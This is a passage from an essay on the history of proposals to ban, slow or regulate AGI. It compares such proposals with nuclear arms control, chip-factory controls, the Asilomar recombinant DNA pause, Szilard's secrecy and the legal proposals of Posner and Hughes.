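A defender can also point out that a ten-year ban that began in 2002 would have ended in 2012, when nobody could have built an AGI anyway. It might have slowed the research leading up to AGI, but it would have used up a lot of political effort at a time when nobody knew what to do with the delay. This reply is good for the early 2000s but gets weaker as AGI gets closer, because a ban of the same length would then delay the dangerous step of building AGI.

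### Coercion by a coalition of states

The premise that no ban would bind everyone rests partly on a bargaining problem. Bostrom observed in 2002 that paying every reluctant country to sign a treaty may be infeasible even when all of them would gain from it. A country whose signature is essential can hold out for a large share of the benefits. If several countries do this, their combined demands can exceed what the others can pay.

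But countries can enforce a treaty against one that has not signed it. In the same paper, Bostrom argued that a powerful nation or a coalition must be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against a country that refuses to cooperate. He considered a scenario in which one laboratory builds a nanotechnological assembler before there is any defence against self-replicating nanobots, and other laboratories are about to catch up. He hoped that most nations would accept thorough monitoring and temporary limits on the use of assemblers. The coalition would first try to persuade the remaining nations to join, and if that failed, it would threaten or use force.

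He wanted the intervention to go no further than necessary, and thought the coalition might owe compensation to the people of the offending country, many of whom would have done nothing wrong. But he held that preventing human extinction would override national sovereignty. In his view, even deciding to proceed without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression, since it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

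This is hard to reconcile with the argument that someone would build AGI regardless. Bostrom himself says that nanotechnology needs no rare isotopes or large, easily identifiable factories, and the absence of such requirements was supposed to make a technology impossible to ban. If a coalition could restrain assemblers for long enough to matter, we cannot conclude that restraining AGI is hopeless just because it lacks the same requirements.

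A defender of the argument can point to several differences between Bostrom's case and AGI. Bostrom stipulates that people can predict the danger with confidence, whereas most AI researchers did not believe AGI was dangerous. His coalition also knows it is waiting for a working defence against replicators. The equivalent for AGI would be a way to build a Friendly one, and nobody could say how long that would take. Force is also a poor option against a state with nuclear weapons, and the coalition's strongest members might be the most tempted to build AGI themselves. Finally, a coalition can only act against projects it can find, and a software project may be easier to hide.

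These differences make coercion less promising for AGI, but some of them could change. Bostrom wanted democracies to discuss the moral case for pre-emption in advance, because they would need public support to act and might not survive the first demonstration of the danger. By that reasoning, disbelief in the danger of AGI was something to try to change. Bostrom had less reason than most to want a campaign to change it, since he hoped an early superintelligence would help with the other risks.

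### Grace's case for slowing AI

Grace's essay came out in December 2022, long after these positions had formed. She wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, often without much thought. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI, but thought the first guess ought to be a strong "probably". She used "slowing" to mean anything from a general drop in funding to a halt on some categories of work until people could be confident it was safe.

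As historical evidence, she listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. In one medical case, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argued that economic incentives can be surprisingly weak even when nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans a year.

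These cases are good evidence that people don't rush to build everything valuable, but weaker evidence about AGI. Penicillin did arrive, as the completion conjecture would predict, and most of the other cases are delays or reductions in use. Few of the technologies offered governments much military advantage. Grace lists nuclear and biological weapons, but wonders whether they might just not be useful.

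Genetic modification of humans is the most instructive example. Grace points out that countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to refrain. Someone in China did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it. Stigma and national laws can therefore restrain a valuable technology almost everywhere without a world government, but someone may still use it. The restraint on human gene editing continued after that breach and remained useful. If Yudkowsky was right about sudden jumps in AI capability, the first breach with AGI could make everyone else's restraint useless.

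Grace also complained about double standards. People who thought coordinating governments and companies was hopeless were willing to attempt a safe machine capable of taking over the world, and to finish it before anyone else built a dangerous one. She did not think it at all obvious that coordination was harder. Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison between the difficulty of raising $100 million and that of changing world politics has this problem, because the money would only pay for an attempt. The project would still have to get Friendly AI right on the first try, which he himself called a technical challenge of extreme difficulty. Even the money was a long way off, since $100 million would have covered two hundred years of the Singularity Institute's spending at its 2011 rate.

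## Why AGI was thought harder to police than nuclear weapons

A treaty against AGI would restrain a government only if the other parties had a good chance of catching it cheating. Governments had spent decades trying to catch one another building nuclear weapons, so people who thought about banning AGI compared the two. They usually concluded that AGI would be much harder to police. That conclusion is reasonable if AGI needs very little computing power, but much weaker if it needs a lot.

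### What gives a nuclear programme away

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, usually highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and bomb-makers generally want it enriched to around 90%. Separating it from the nearly identical uranium-238 takes a large plant full of specialised equipment. Getting plutonium requires irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extracting the plutonium from the highly radioactive fuel. Making a bomb is relatively easy once you have the fissile material, as Anthony Berglas observed when he proposed a moratorium on faster computer chips.

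The fuel is therefore an expensive bottleneck. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion in 1945, or $25–30 billion in 2012 money, and employed about 130,000 people, according to *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Such plants are hard to hide from satellites. Reactors give off heat, reprocessing plants release telltale gases, and seismometers in other countries can detect an underground test.

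Inspectors can also count the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks each country's records against what its inspectors measure at declared sites, and uses seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. To cheat, a government has to divert fuel and explain the shortfall, or build a second set of plants and keep them secret.

### Why AGI looked different

An AGI would be a program running on computers, which are widely used for other purposes. An inspector looking at a room full of them could not tell whether they were running a payroll or an AGI project. If ordinary computers are enough to build an AGI, inspectors would have no equivalent of fissile material to weigh or seal.

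Programs are also easy to copy. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, but someone who steals an AGI needs only a machine that can run it. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that even if the first AGIs were expensive to develop, they could spread quickly because copies would be cheap. Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify, because a government can dismantle a warhead in front of inspectors but can't show them that it has kept no copy of a program.

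An AGI project would also produce nothing like a nuclear test. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) pointed out that nuclear weapons work tends to have large physical effects that other countries can observe from a distance. They thought it would be much harder to discover that a country was breaking a ban on AGI.

### McGinnis's case against prohibition

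John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, used the nuclear comparison to argue against any ban. His essay *Accelerating AI*, published in the online companion to the university's law review, addressed the fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines and that military robots would make war more destructive. He thought both fears were exaggerated and that laws against either technology were "certain to be ineffective", at least with the technology and geopolitics of the time.

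McGinnis argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, rogue nations would have more incentive to develop it. He thought this would hurt the whole world because the United States, in his view, keeps the peace and has more to gain from peace than other countries do. He expected a worldwide agreement to run into the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament. It was hard if not impossible to persuade countries like Iran and North Korea to give up nuclear arms, and he believed international institutions were already unable to verify a nuclear ban.

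He expected verifying an AI ban to be far harder still. Building a bomb involves relatively few technologies, while there are many routes to strong AI (his term for AGI) and researchers would probably discover more. Few groups other than states have the resources to build a bomb, but AI research "can be done in a garage", and institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, given how easy the research was and how much money people could make from it.

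McGinnis also attacked Joy's proposal that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath not to do research that could lead to AI able to displace humanity. Many would refuse because they disagreed with Joy's predictions. Governments would stop others from keeping the oath, for the sake of national defence, and private industry would offer large rewards for breaking it. Even scientists who wanted to comply would struggle, because it is difficult to predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run, a problem that applies to treaties too.

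However, McGinnis compares building a bomb with researching AI, which makes the difference look bigger than it is. Studying nuclear physics is cheap too, and universities teach it all over the world. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the expensive step between knowing how a bomb works and having one. McGinnis needed to show that AGI has no such step. AI research at colleges in 2010 doesn't show this, because no college had built an AGI.

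### Paying for Friendly AI instead

McGinnis wanted the government to fund Friendly AI. He argued that people fear AI partly because they imagine it as human. Animals put their own welfare first because this made them more likely to pass on their genes, but AI will not be a direct product of evolution and need not want power. He allowed that it still might, if developers created AIs through a tournament in which successive versions defeat one another, or if a will to power emerged from some line of research. He considered indifference to people the greatest problem, but thought it "much more easily cured" than malevolence, since programmers could make an AI weigh human values.

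He did not think the government knew enough to write clear requirements for a Friendly AI project. Offering a prize would also be difficult, because nobody had defined the winning entry clearly enough. He therefore proposed research grants like those the US National Institutes of Health gives for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. The programme would start cheaply and expand if it made progress towards Friendly AI.

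McGinnis argued that a publicly funded grant programme would encourage AI developers to take safety seriously, and that its AIs might help prevent dangers from other AIs if they kept a head start in computing power. He also expected AI to help governments judge the risks and benefits of other fast-moving technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. He agreed with the Singularity Institute that relinquishment was infeasible. But he read the institute as wanting the government not to intervene, and he thought Friendly AI needed government support to beat less friendly versions.

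The plan depended on Friendly AI being fairly easy to build. Nobody yet knew how to choose an AI's goals, so telling programmers to include human values mostly restated the task. McGinnis thought that a substantial possibility of building a Friendly AI would remove the existential threat, but someone could still build an unfriendly one.

His recommendation is also hard to reconcile with his case against prohibition. A government programme's lead in computing power offers limited protection if someone can build an AGI in a garage. If that lead would keep the world safe, computing power matters a great deal, and a treaty might be able to restrict it.

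### Cheating in secret

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the economist James Miller, in *Singularity rising* (2012), suggested that a country falling behind in a race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected to lose most of its own people in the retaliation. Every country would have an interest in avoiding this, but a government could pursue AGI in secret so easily that most governments might break a treaty against it.

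A government would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *P* if other governments caught it, which they would do with probability *d*. It would expect to benefit from cheating whenever (1 − *d*) × *G* is greater than *d* × *P*, so deterring it requires *d* to be at least *G* / (*G* + *P*). If the gain from a secret AGI is nine times the loss from punishment, the other governments need a 90% chance of catching the cheat. They also need to catch it before it finishes the AGI, because afterwards they may be unable to punish it.

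Secrecy would also harm governments that kept the treaty, since they couldn't easily prove they were complying. If Miller was right about first strikes, a false suspicion could be as dangerous as a real violation.

But all of this depends on *d* being low, and Sotala and Yampolskiy were not sure that it was. They accepted that AGI is much harder to detect than nuclear technology, but said that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect. A large project has to hire specialists and buy equipment, and it leaves financial records. Shulman hoped that AI itself might one day make inspection easier. Sotala and Yampolskiy's point doesn't depend on that, though it does depend on the project being large.

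### Where narrow AI ends

Even an inspector with full access to a project would need to know what the treaty forbade, and Goertzel and Pitt argued that nobody could specify this. They believed that narrow AI and AGI were conceptually distinct, but they knew of no way to separate narrow AI from work towards AGI that was clear enough for government policy. They asked at exactly what level of intelligence a government should ban a search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI but reached no definitive conclusions.

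Goertzel and Pitt's own project, OpenCog, was an example. It aimed at AGI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and the team had developed some of them partly for that purpose. Goertzel and Pitt had an obvious interest in a ban failing, but the example is still a good one, because an inspector looking at a single module could not tell whether it was meant for AGI or narrow AI.

A vague ban would either cover useful products or leave a large loophole. Goertzel and Pitt asked how a government that had banned AI-based trading would stop a hedge fund programmer from swapping an approved statistical formula for better machine learning code. They also found it hard to imagine the US government forcing people back from Google to the search engines of 1997 on the grounds that Google's language processing was a step towards AGI. They considered nuclear power, which governments had slowed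 down, an easier case because it belonged to a single sector with relatively modest economic benefits, its risks were immediate, and everyone knew what the restrictions covered.

They expected a ban to fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a dramatic achievement that would convince the public AGI was close. Before it, governments would see only useful narrow AI. Afterwards, AGI would look too valuable to give up, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. The one exception they saw was a long technical delay after that moment, which might give countries time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

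AGI is hard to define, but nuclear regulators face a similar problem. Uranium enrichment is a continuous scale from power-station fuel to bomb fuel, and nothing sudden happens at 20%, where uranium officially becomes highly enriched. The line works because inspectors can measure enrichment and most civilian users don't need to cross it. Likewise, a ban on AGI wouldn't need a perfect definition, or need to abolish the search engines people already had, if inspectors could measure something that dangerous projects needed and most harmless ones did not. But in 2012 nobody had identified such a quantity for a program that might run on ordinary computers.

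The problem remained after the early debate. In a 2025 talk in favour of a treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly because inspectors would have to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI.

### Chip factories as the bottleneck

Computing hardware was the most promising thing to measure. Branwen argued that governments could slow the growth of computing power by controlling the factories that make advanced chips. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number fell as the technology improved. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre scale, but only five could at around 20 nanometres.

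Cost explains most of this. A chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and by 2012 the Taiwanese company TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on one plant. Branwen did not expect regulation to drive production into small workshops, because chips get cheap only when companies make them in enormous numbers. Unlike an illegal drug laboratory, which can fit in a bathroom, a leading chip factory would be very hard to hide because it needs huge clean rooms, miles of piping for ultrapure water and as much as 60 megawatts of power.

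The factories are also fragile. In December 2010 a drop in voltage lasting less than a tenth of a second interrupted production at a memory-chip plant belonging to Toshiba and SanDisk. The plant took two days to return to full operation and lost a fifth of its production for the quarter.

Branwen thought that advanced chips might be easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect. North Korea had managed to build a few crude bombs, but keeping up the historical pace of progress in computing would be more like doubling the power of those bombs every eighteen months. A secret factory making outdated chips would not keep up that pace, so inspectors could tolerate some cheating.

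But someone must also be willing to close a chip factory once it is found. Branwen considered China unlikely to agree to controls, and expected it to have advanced factories of its own eventually. He was almost certain that no country would bomb a chip factory to delay AGI. The United States had declined to attack the Soviet nuclear programme even when the United States was the only nuclear power, and Branwen thought the case for an attack had been much clearer then. His essay shows that advanced chip-making would be easy to detect and physically easy to disrupt, but it gives little reason to expect governments to cooperate. He also did not try to show that slowing chip progress would be a good idea.

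He was writing about brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, rather than AGI in general. He cited estimates that emulation would take between 10^18 and 10^43 operations per second. An AGI written from scratch might need far less. If so, slower chips would delay emulation and make it more likely that the AGI came first.

### The premise that AGI would be cheap

The early arguments therefore depend on how much hardware AGI would need. McGinnis assumed it would need very little when he wrote about garages. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Miller also held that AGI needed much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons. Goertzel and Pitt relied on a similar assumption when they said violations would be hard to discover. Yudkowsky thought more computing power could make up for less insight, which implies that a small machine might be enough for someone who understood intelligence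 very well.

The available estimates of the brain's computing power did not show that a garage would be enough to build AGI. Bostrom had put the brain's effective capacity at around 10^17 operations per second, while the roboticist Hans Moravec had put it at 10^14. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer managed about 10^16 on a slightly different measure, which was roughly a tenth of Bostrom's estimate and a hundred times Moravec's. McGinnis himself expected computers to match the brain only between 2025 and 2030. His claim about garages would hold only if AGI were much more efficient than a brain, or after a wait of fifteen years or more.

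Computing power had been getting cheaper for decades, so it was not unreasonable to expect that to continue. If it did, a project that needed a supercomputer in 2012 might eventually run on a desktop. This supports the view that AGI would become hard to police, but it also implies that there might first be a period when only large, visible projects could build it.

These estimates also cover only running a mind, and producing one may take far more computation. If AGI is a software problem, as early writers thought, developing it might need little more than ordinary office computers. If developers instead have to train a system on enormous amounts of data, they need large amounts of hardware before they have an AGI, and inspectors can look for that hardware.

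So far, the leading AI models have needed large amounts of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the scale of AI training, and MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal explains that large training runs currently produce the most advanced AI. But the *Summary* adds that better algorithms and hardware will reduce the resources needed over time, so the premise that AGI can be built with few resources, though wrong about today's leading models, may later prove right.

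## What Asilomar and nuclear arms control were taken to show

People have sometimes held back from dangerous technology they could develop. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments with DNA, and from the 1960s governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons. AI risk writers studied both cases to learn whether anyone could restrain AGI. Carl Shulman compared AGI with nuclear weapons in 2009, and Katja Grace wrote two historical case studies for MIRI in 2015.

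### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put the experiment on hold after talking to colleagues. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger, and it set up a committee under Berg.

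In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to postpone experiments that gave bacteria genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, in California, recommended that research resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers and weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory. The conference ruled out a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. The rules loosened as evidence of safety accumulated.

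Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked whether the conference was a good precedent for work on AI risk. She chose six features to compare after talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell about why such work looked unpromising. The first three are that the danger is novel, few eminent scientists worry about it, and predicting it takes complicated reasoning. The others are that the precautions are of little use if the danger isn't real, people get little feedback on whether the precautions are working, and the work starts at least fifteen years ahead of the danger.

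Asilomar shared four of these features to a fair degree, but it had far more scientific support. Three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes. The experiments that worried people were already possible, so it was also not an example of early action. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence about whether people can prepare for a danger decades in advance, as the AI risk community was trying to do.

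The pause before the Asilomar conference is better evidence about restraint. Nobody enforced it and some scientists disagreed with it, yet everyone observed it. They could easily have broken it. Berg told Grace that a student in his laboratory had discovered an enzyme that made the work simple enough for a high school, using ingredients anyone could buy. McGinnis inferred that a ban on AI research would be futile because the research is cheap. The pause counts against this inference, since research that is cheap and easy to hide doesn't always go ahead. But the biologists gave up only a few kinds of experiment, and they knew that the conference would soon reconsider the pause.

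We don't know whether the scientists would have given up more, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe and nobody had to decide whether to close the field. Grace found reasons to doubt that they would have closed it. Many wanted to avoid outside regulation and get on with their work, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever constrain science. Berg and two other leading participants noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be.

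Grace also considered how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. If organisms that cause stomach aches escape from a laboratory once a month, precautions that halve the rate prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions delay the disaster by one month on average. The same would be true of guidelines for AGI if one accident could be fatal.

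### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard acted much earlier. According to AI Impacts, by 1934 he had patented the nuclear chain reaction and foreseen its use in explosives, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret. A patent is an unusual way to hide an idea, and in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how Szilard had expected it to help. She concluded that it was unclear whether he wanted to hide the technology or bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent did neither.

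German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Szilard was afraid that Germany would build a bomb, so in early 1939 he asked physicists in other countries not to publish results about whether a chain reaction was possible. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined, and that April his group published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction requires at least one of those neutrons, on average, to cause another fission. The estimate was well above one, so physicists everywhere could see that a bomb might be possible.

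Grace's second case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, examined the claim, sometimes made, that Szilard had predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk from it. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews, and MIRI cautioned that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions (*New report*, 2015). She found that his predictions were good and that he had caused scientists to withhold many sensitive results. Their secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She also found that Joliot-Curie's paper had led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

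Szilard's secrecy was what Yudkowsky would call a unanimous strategy, since one group could defeat it by publishing. It still had some value, because some results stayed secret and the others took time to exploit. Szilard's case is also a poor model for a halt, since he was trying to stop Germany from getting the bomb first. He persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in a letter dated 2 August 1939, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace thought the letter mattered less, because the committee Roosevelt set up in response doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to accelerate later.

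Scientists who help start a project may not control what happens next. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviewed a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco accepted a weak version of the report's thesis, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with, but was less convinced that they must make the decisions themselves.

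### The Baruch Plan and later treaties

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mining. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that the United States would have handed over its nuclear capacity to the agency. The permanent members of the Security Council would also have given up their vetoes on nuclear weapons, so that a violator could not block its own punishment. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

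In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used this episode to consider what a country might do with a temporary but decisive lead. He thought the United States could have tried to preserve its monopoly by attacking, or threatening to attack, anyone who started a nuclear programme. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Nick Bostrom*, he observed that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell both advocated a nuclear strike, or the threat of one, to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States could also have used its monopoly as a bargaining chip to create a strong international authority, and Bostrom treated the Baruch Plan as an attempt at this. He wrote that Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

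The failure is discouraging for anyone who wants an AGI treaty. Governments knew what an atomic bomb could do, and few countries could hope to build one soon, yet the two main powers couldn't agree on who should disarm first or who should judge violations. An AGI treaty would raise similar questions, and its negotiators would also have to persuade governments that the danger was real.

Governments had more success with narrower agreements. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. Non-proliferation treaties now commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The United States and Russia verified New START by observing each other from a distance, exchanging data and inspecting sites, according to the Federation of American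 Scientists. The American and Soviet stockpiles once stood at about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads. They have fallen to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports. But only two of the nine nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals.

For AGI, the non-proliferation treaties are a more relevant success than the arms reduction treaties. Cutting an arsenal from 31,000 warheads to 4,000 makes a war less destructive, but limiting the number of AGIs would not help if the first one can destroy humanity. Under non-proliferation treaties, countries agree not to build something they don't yet have, as they would under a ban on AGI. Non-proliferation has failed several times, though, and the world has survived those failures.

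### Shulman's case that states might cooperate

Several writers wanted to slow AI through regulation to allow more time to make it safe. Some Singularity enthusiasts replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman responded in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) by asking how AGI differed from nuclear weapons. He developed the comparison in a 2011 paper with Stuart Armstrong, which argued that states would gain more from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

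States can live with a new nuclear power. Deterrence has been stable, existing powers protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But an AI that could start an intelligence explosion would endanger every other state as soon as someone developed it, because it might cause an accident that killed everyone or let its owner disarm all rivals. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of even a few months could put one country many technological generations ahead.

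A technology this destabilising gives states a reason to race, but it also makes the race worse for them. Suppose that two equally matched countries value sole control of AGI at 1, and value both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, each country can expect 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If each values half the benefits at 0.5, a treaty that shares them equally and cuts the risk to 10% is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, so both should prefer the treaty. A country that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning expects 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, from racing and will refuse. It might accept if it values half the benefits nearly as much as all of them. If it values half at 0.8, for example, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

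States are most likely to cooperate if they believe the danger is real, don't know who would win, and expect a fair share of the benefits. They also have to trust the inspections, because a country that prefers the treaty to a race might do better still by cheating. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's 2009 paper when it argues that better government surveillance makes it harder for private AI developers to stay hidden. A government's own secret project would be harder to detect.

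Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risks, because AI promised such large benefits. They were more hopeful about agreements short of relinquishment that would avoid a race, allow careful development, and share the benefits among all powers.

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, has since published the objection that some nuclear agreements depend partly on the parties accepting that they are equal and vulnerable to each other. A race that could give the winner a permanent monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. During the Cold War, a country that caught its rival cheating still had its own bombs, but a country that lost a race to AGI might be unable to retaliate.

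We also can't learn from history how governments would weigh a military advantage against a large risk of human extinction. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. As Shulman and Armstrong pointed out, leaders therefore never had to decide whether to give up the bomb because of that risk.

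### How well the analogies fit AGI

Having few parties helped in both cases. Martin Rees suspected that the small size of the field made consensus easier at Asilomar, and the main nuclear arms reductions needed only two governments to agree. Few people were trying to build AGI before 2015, which favoured an early agreement, but those few were unusually committed to building it, and many others could have joined them later. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, summarised in *AI arms race*, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can also increase the danger of an AI disaster.

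AGI would lack the visible materials and facilities that help nuclear inspectors. Asilomar shows that people can sometimes keep an agreement without inspectors, but academic biologists had little to gain from secret experiments because they made their careers by publishing. A secret AGI could be extremely valuable to a government or company even if it never published anything about it.

Commercial value makes a ban harder, though it needn't prevent safety rules. Berg thought people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once they saw the prospect of commercial products. Yet companies later followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic laboratories, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Nuclear bombs never had a comparable consumer market, so nuclear arms control is a poor guide to how companies would react to a ban on AGI.

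Berg's committee could ask for a short pause because it planned to end the pause with a conference. A halt on AGI until someone knew how to build a Friendly one would have no obvious end date. Non-proliferation has lasted for decades, but non-nuclear states get benefits from it, including protection by allies and access to civilian nuclear technology. A long halt on AGI would probably have to come with similar benefits.

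The biologists could also name the experiments they wanted to stop, and negotiators could define a nuclear test, but nobody had an equally clear description of dangerous AI research. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* notes that the Asilomar approach largely equated safety with physically containing engineered organisms, which doesn't necessarily work for organisms people intend to release, such as genetically modified crops. Containment would also be a poor safeguard for an AGI that people wanted to use to run companies or conduct research in the outside world.

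AI researchers later held their own conference at Asilomar, in January 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported that they discussed AI's opportunities and how to make it beneficial (CSER 2017). They met without calling for a moratorium, though Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* suggests reserving the name "Asilomar" for a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until they can meet to settle the issues.

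## Early surveys and legal proposals on regulating AGI

The precautions biologists agreed on at Asilomar had force because the US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its grants. From 2004, a few lawyers and policy writers proposed stronger controls that would let a public authority refuse permission for research that might kill everyone. Most of them were writing about several technologies and treated AGI as one of the more distant dangers.

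### Posner's review board

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), the book examined four dangers, including asteroid impacts and a catastrophic chain reaction. AGI was not among them. Posner thought dedicated work on AGI could wait, though people should gather more information in the meantime.

His main legal proposal could still have covered AGI. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a new law would require scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic risks assessment board. The board would review projects before the research began and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Early review matters because a disaster could leave nobody to punish. But the board would have authority only in the United States, so a researcher it turned down could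 move abroad.

The board would also have to decide how much risk is undue. When physicists feared that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, one of them, Arthur Compton, suggested that losing the war to the Nazis would be better than accepting a chance of three in a million or more. With the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, a risk of that size amounts to about 19,000 expected deaths. The board's decision would have depended on whose estimates it believed. If it had used Compton's limit and believed the 10–20% risk attributed to FHI's researchers, it would have forbidden every AGI project. If it had asked leading AI professors instead, it would probably have approved them all.

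The Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) complained that Posner did little to fix the bad incentives that had kept people from preparing for catastrophes. The reviewer expected Posner's proposed centre for catastrophic-risk assessment and response to have some incentive to convince people of risks, to justify its existence. Scientists have the opposite bias, towards dismissing concerns about harm from their own research. A board judging a field would need members from outside the field who still understood it.

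### Hughes's case for agencies over bans

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted governments to regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies. Each government would put a state agency in charge, and the agencies would cooperate internationally. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) accepted that the dangers Joy described were real but rejected both relinquishment and moratoria because they "cannot and will not be implemented".

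He gave three main reasons. Governments had never found it politically feasible to completely prohibit a technology that also had beneficial uses. A ban would stop law-abiding countries from researching defences against those that cheated. And new technology might protect people from natural dangers such as epidemics and asteroids, so over several decades giving it up might be riskier than developing it.

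People who favour relinquishment often cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. Hughes thought it a bad precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research. Governments had renounced a use of the technology and kept the technology. The treaty also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. In 2001 the United States abandoned talks on adding inspections, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own biodefence work. (Hughes describes this as leaving the convention, but the United States remained a party to it.)

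Hughes preferred the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the safety of peaceful nuclear power and investigates suspected weapons programmes. He wanted international bodies that could verify whether governments kept their agreements and impose compelling sanctions if they didn't. He noted that intellectual property law was then the only international regulation covering the sale of computers that might develop a will of their own.

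His objection to a moratorium also applies to this plan. He admitted that the United Nations could not make Iran or North Korea cooperate with nuclear inspectors, and that its members would not let it create a force able to enforce world law. If that makes a moratorium impossible, it makes his regulatory regime nearly impossible too. Regulation is easier to agree on, because companies can keep selling products under it and fewer of them would fight it, but it is no easier to enforce against a government that wants to cheat.

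Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues, writing in 2009 about the law and safety of robots, were more willing to consider a ban. They worried less about extinction than about AGI forcing society to replace its human-centred values with a dual system of human and robot values. By this reasoning, society might have to delay even a perfectly Friendly AI.

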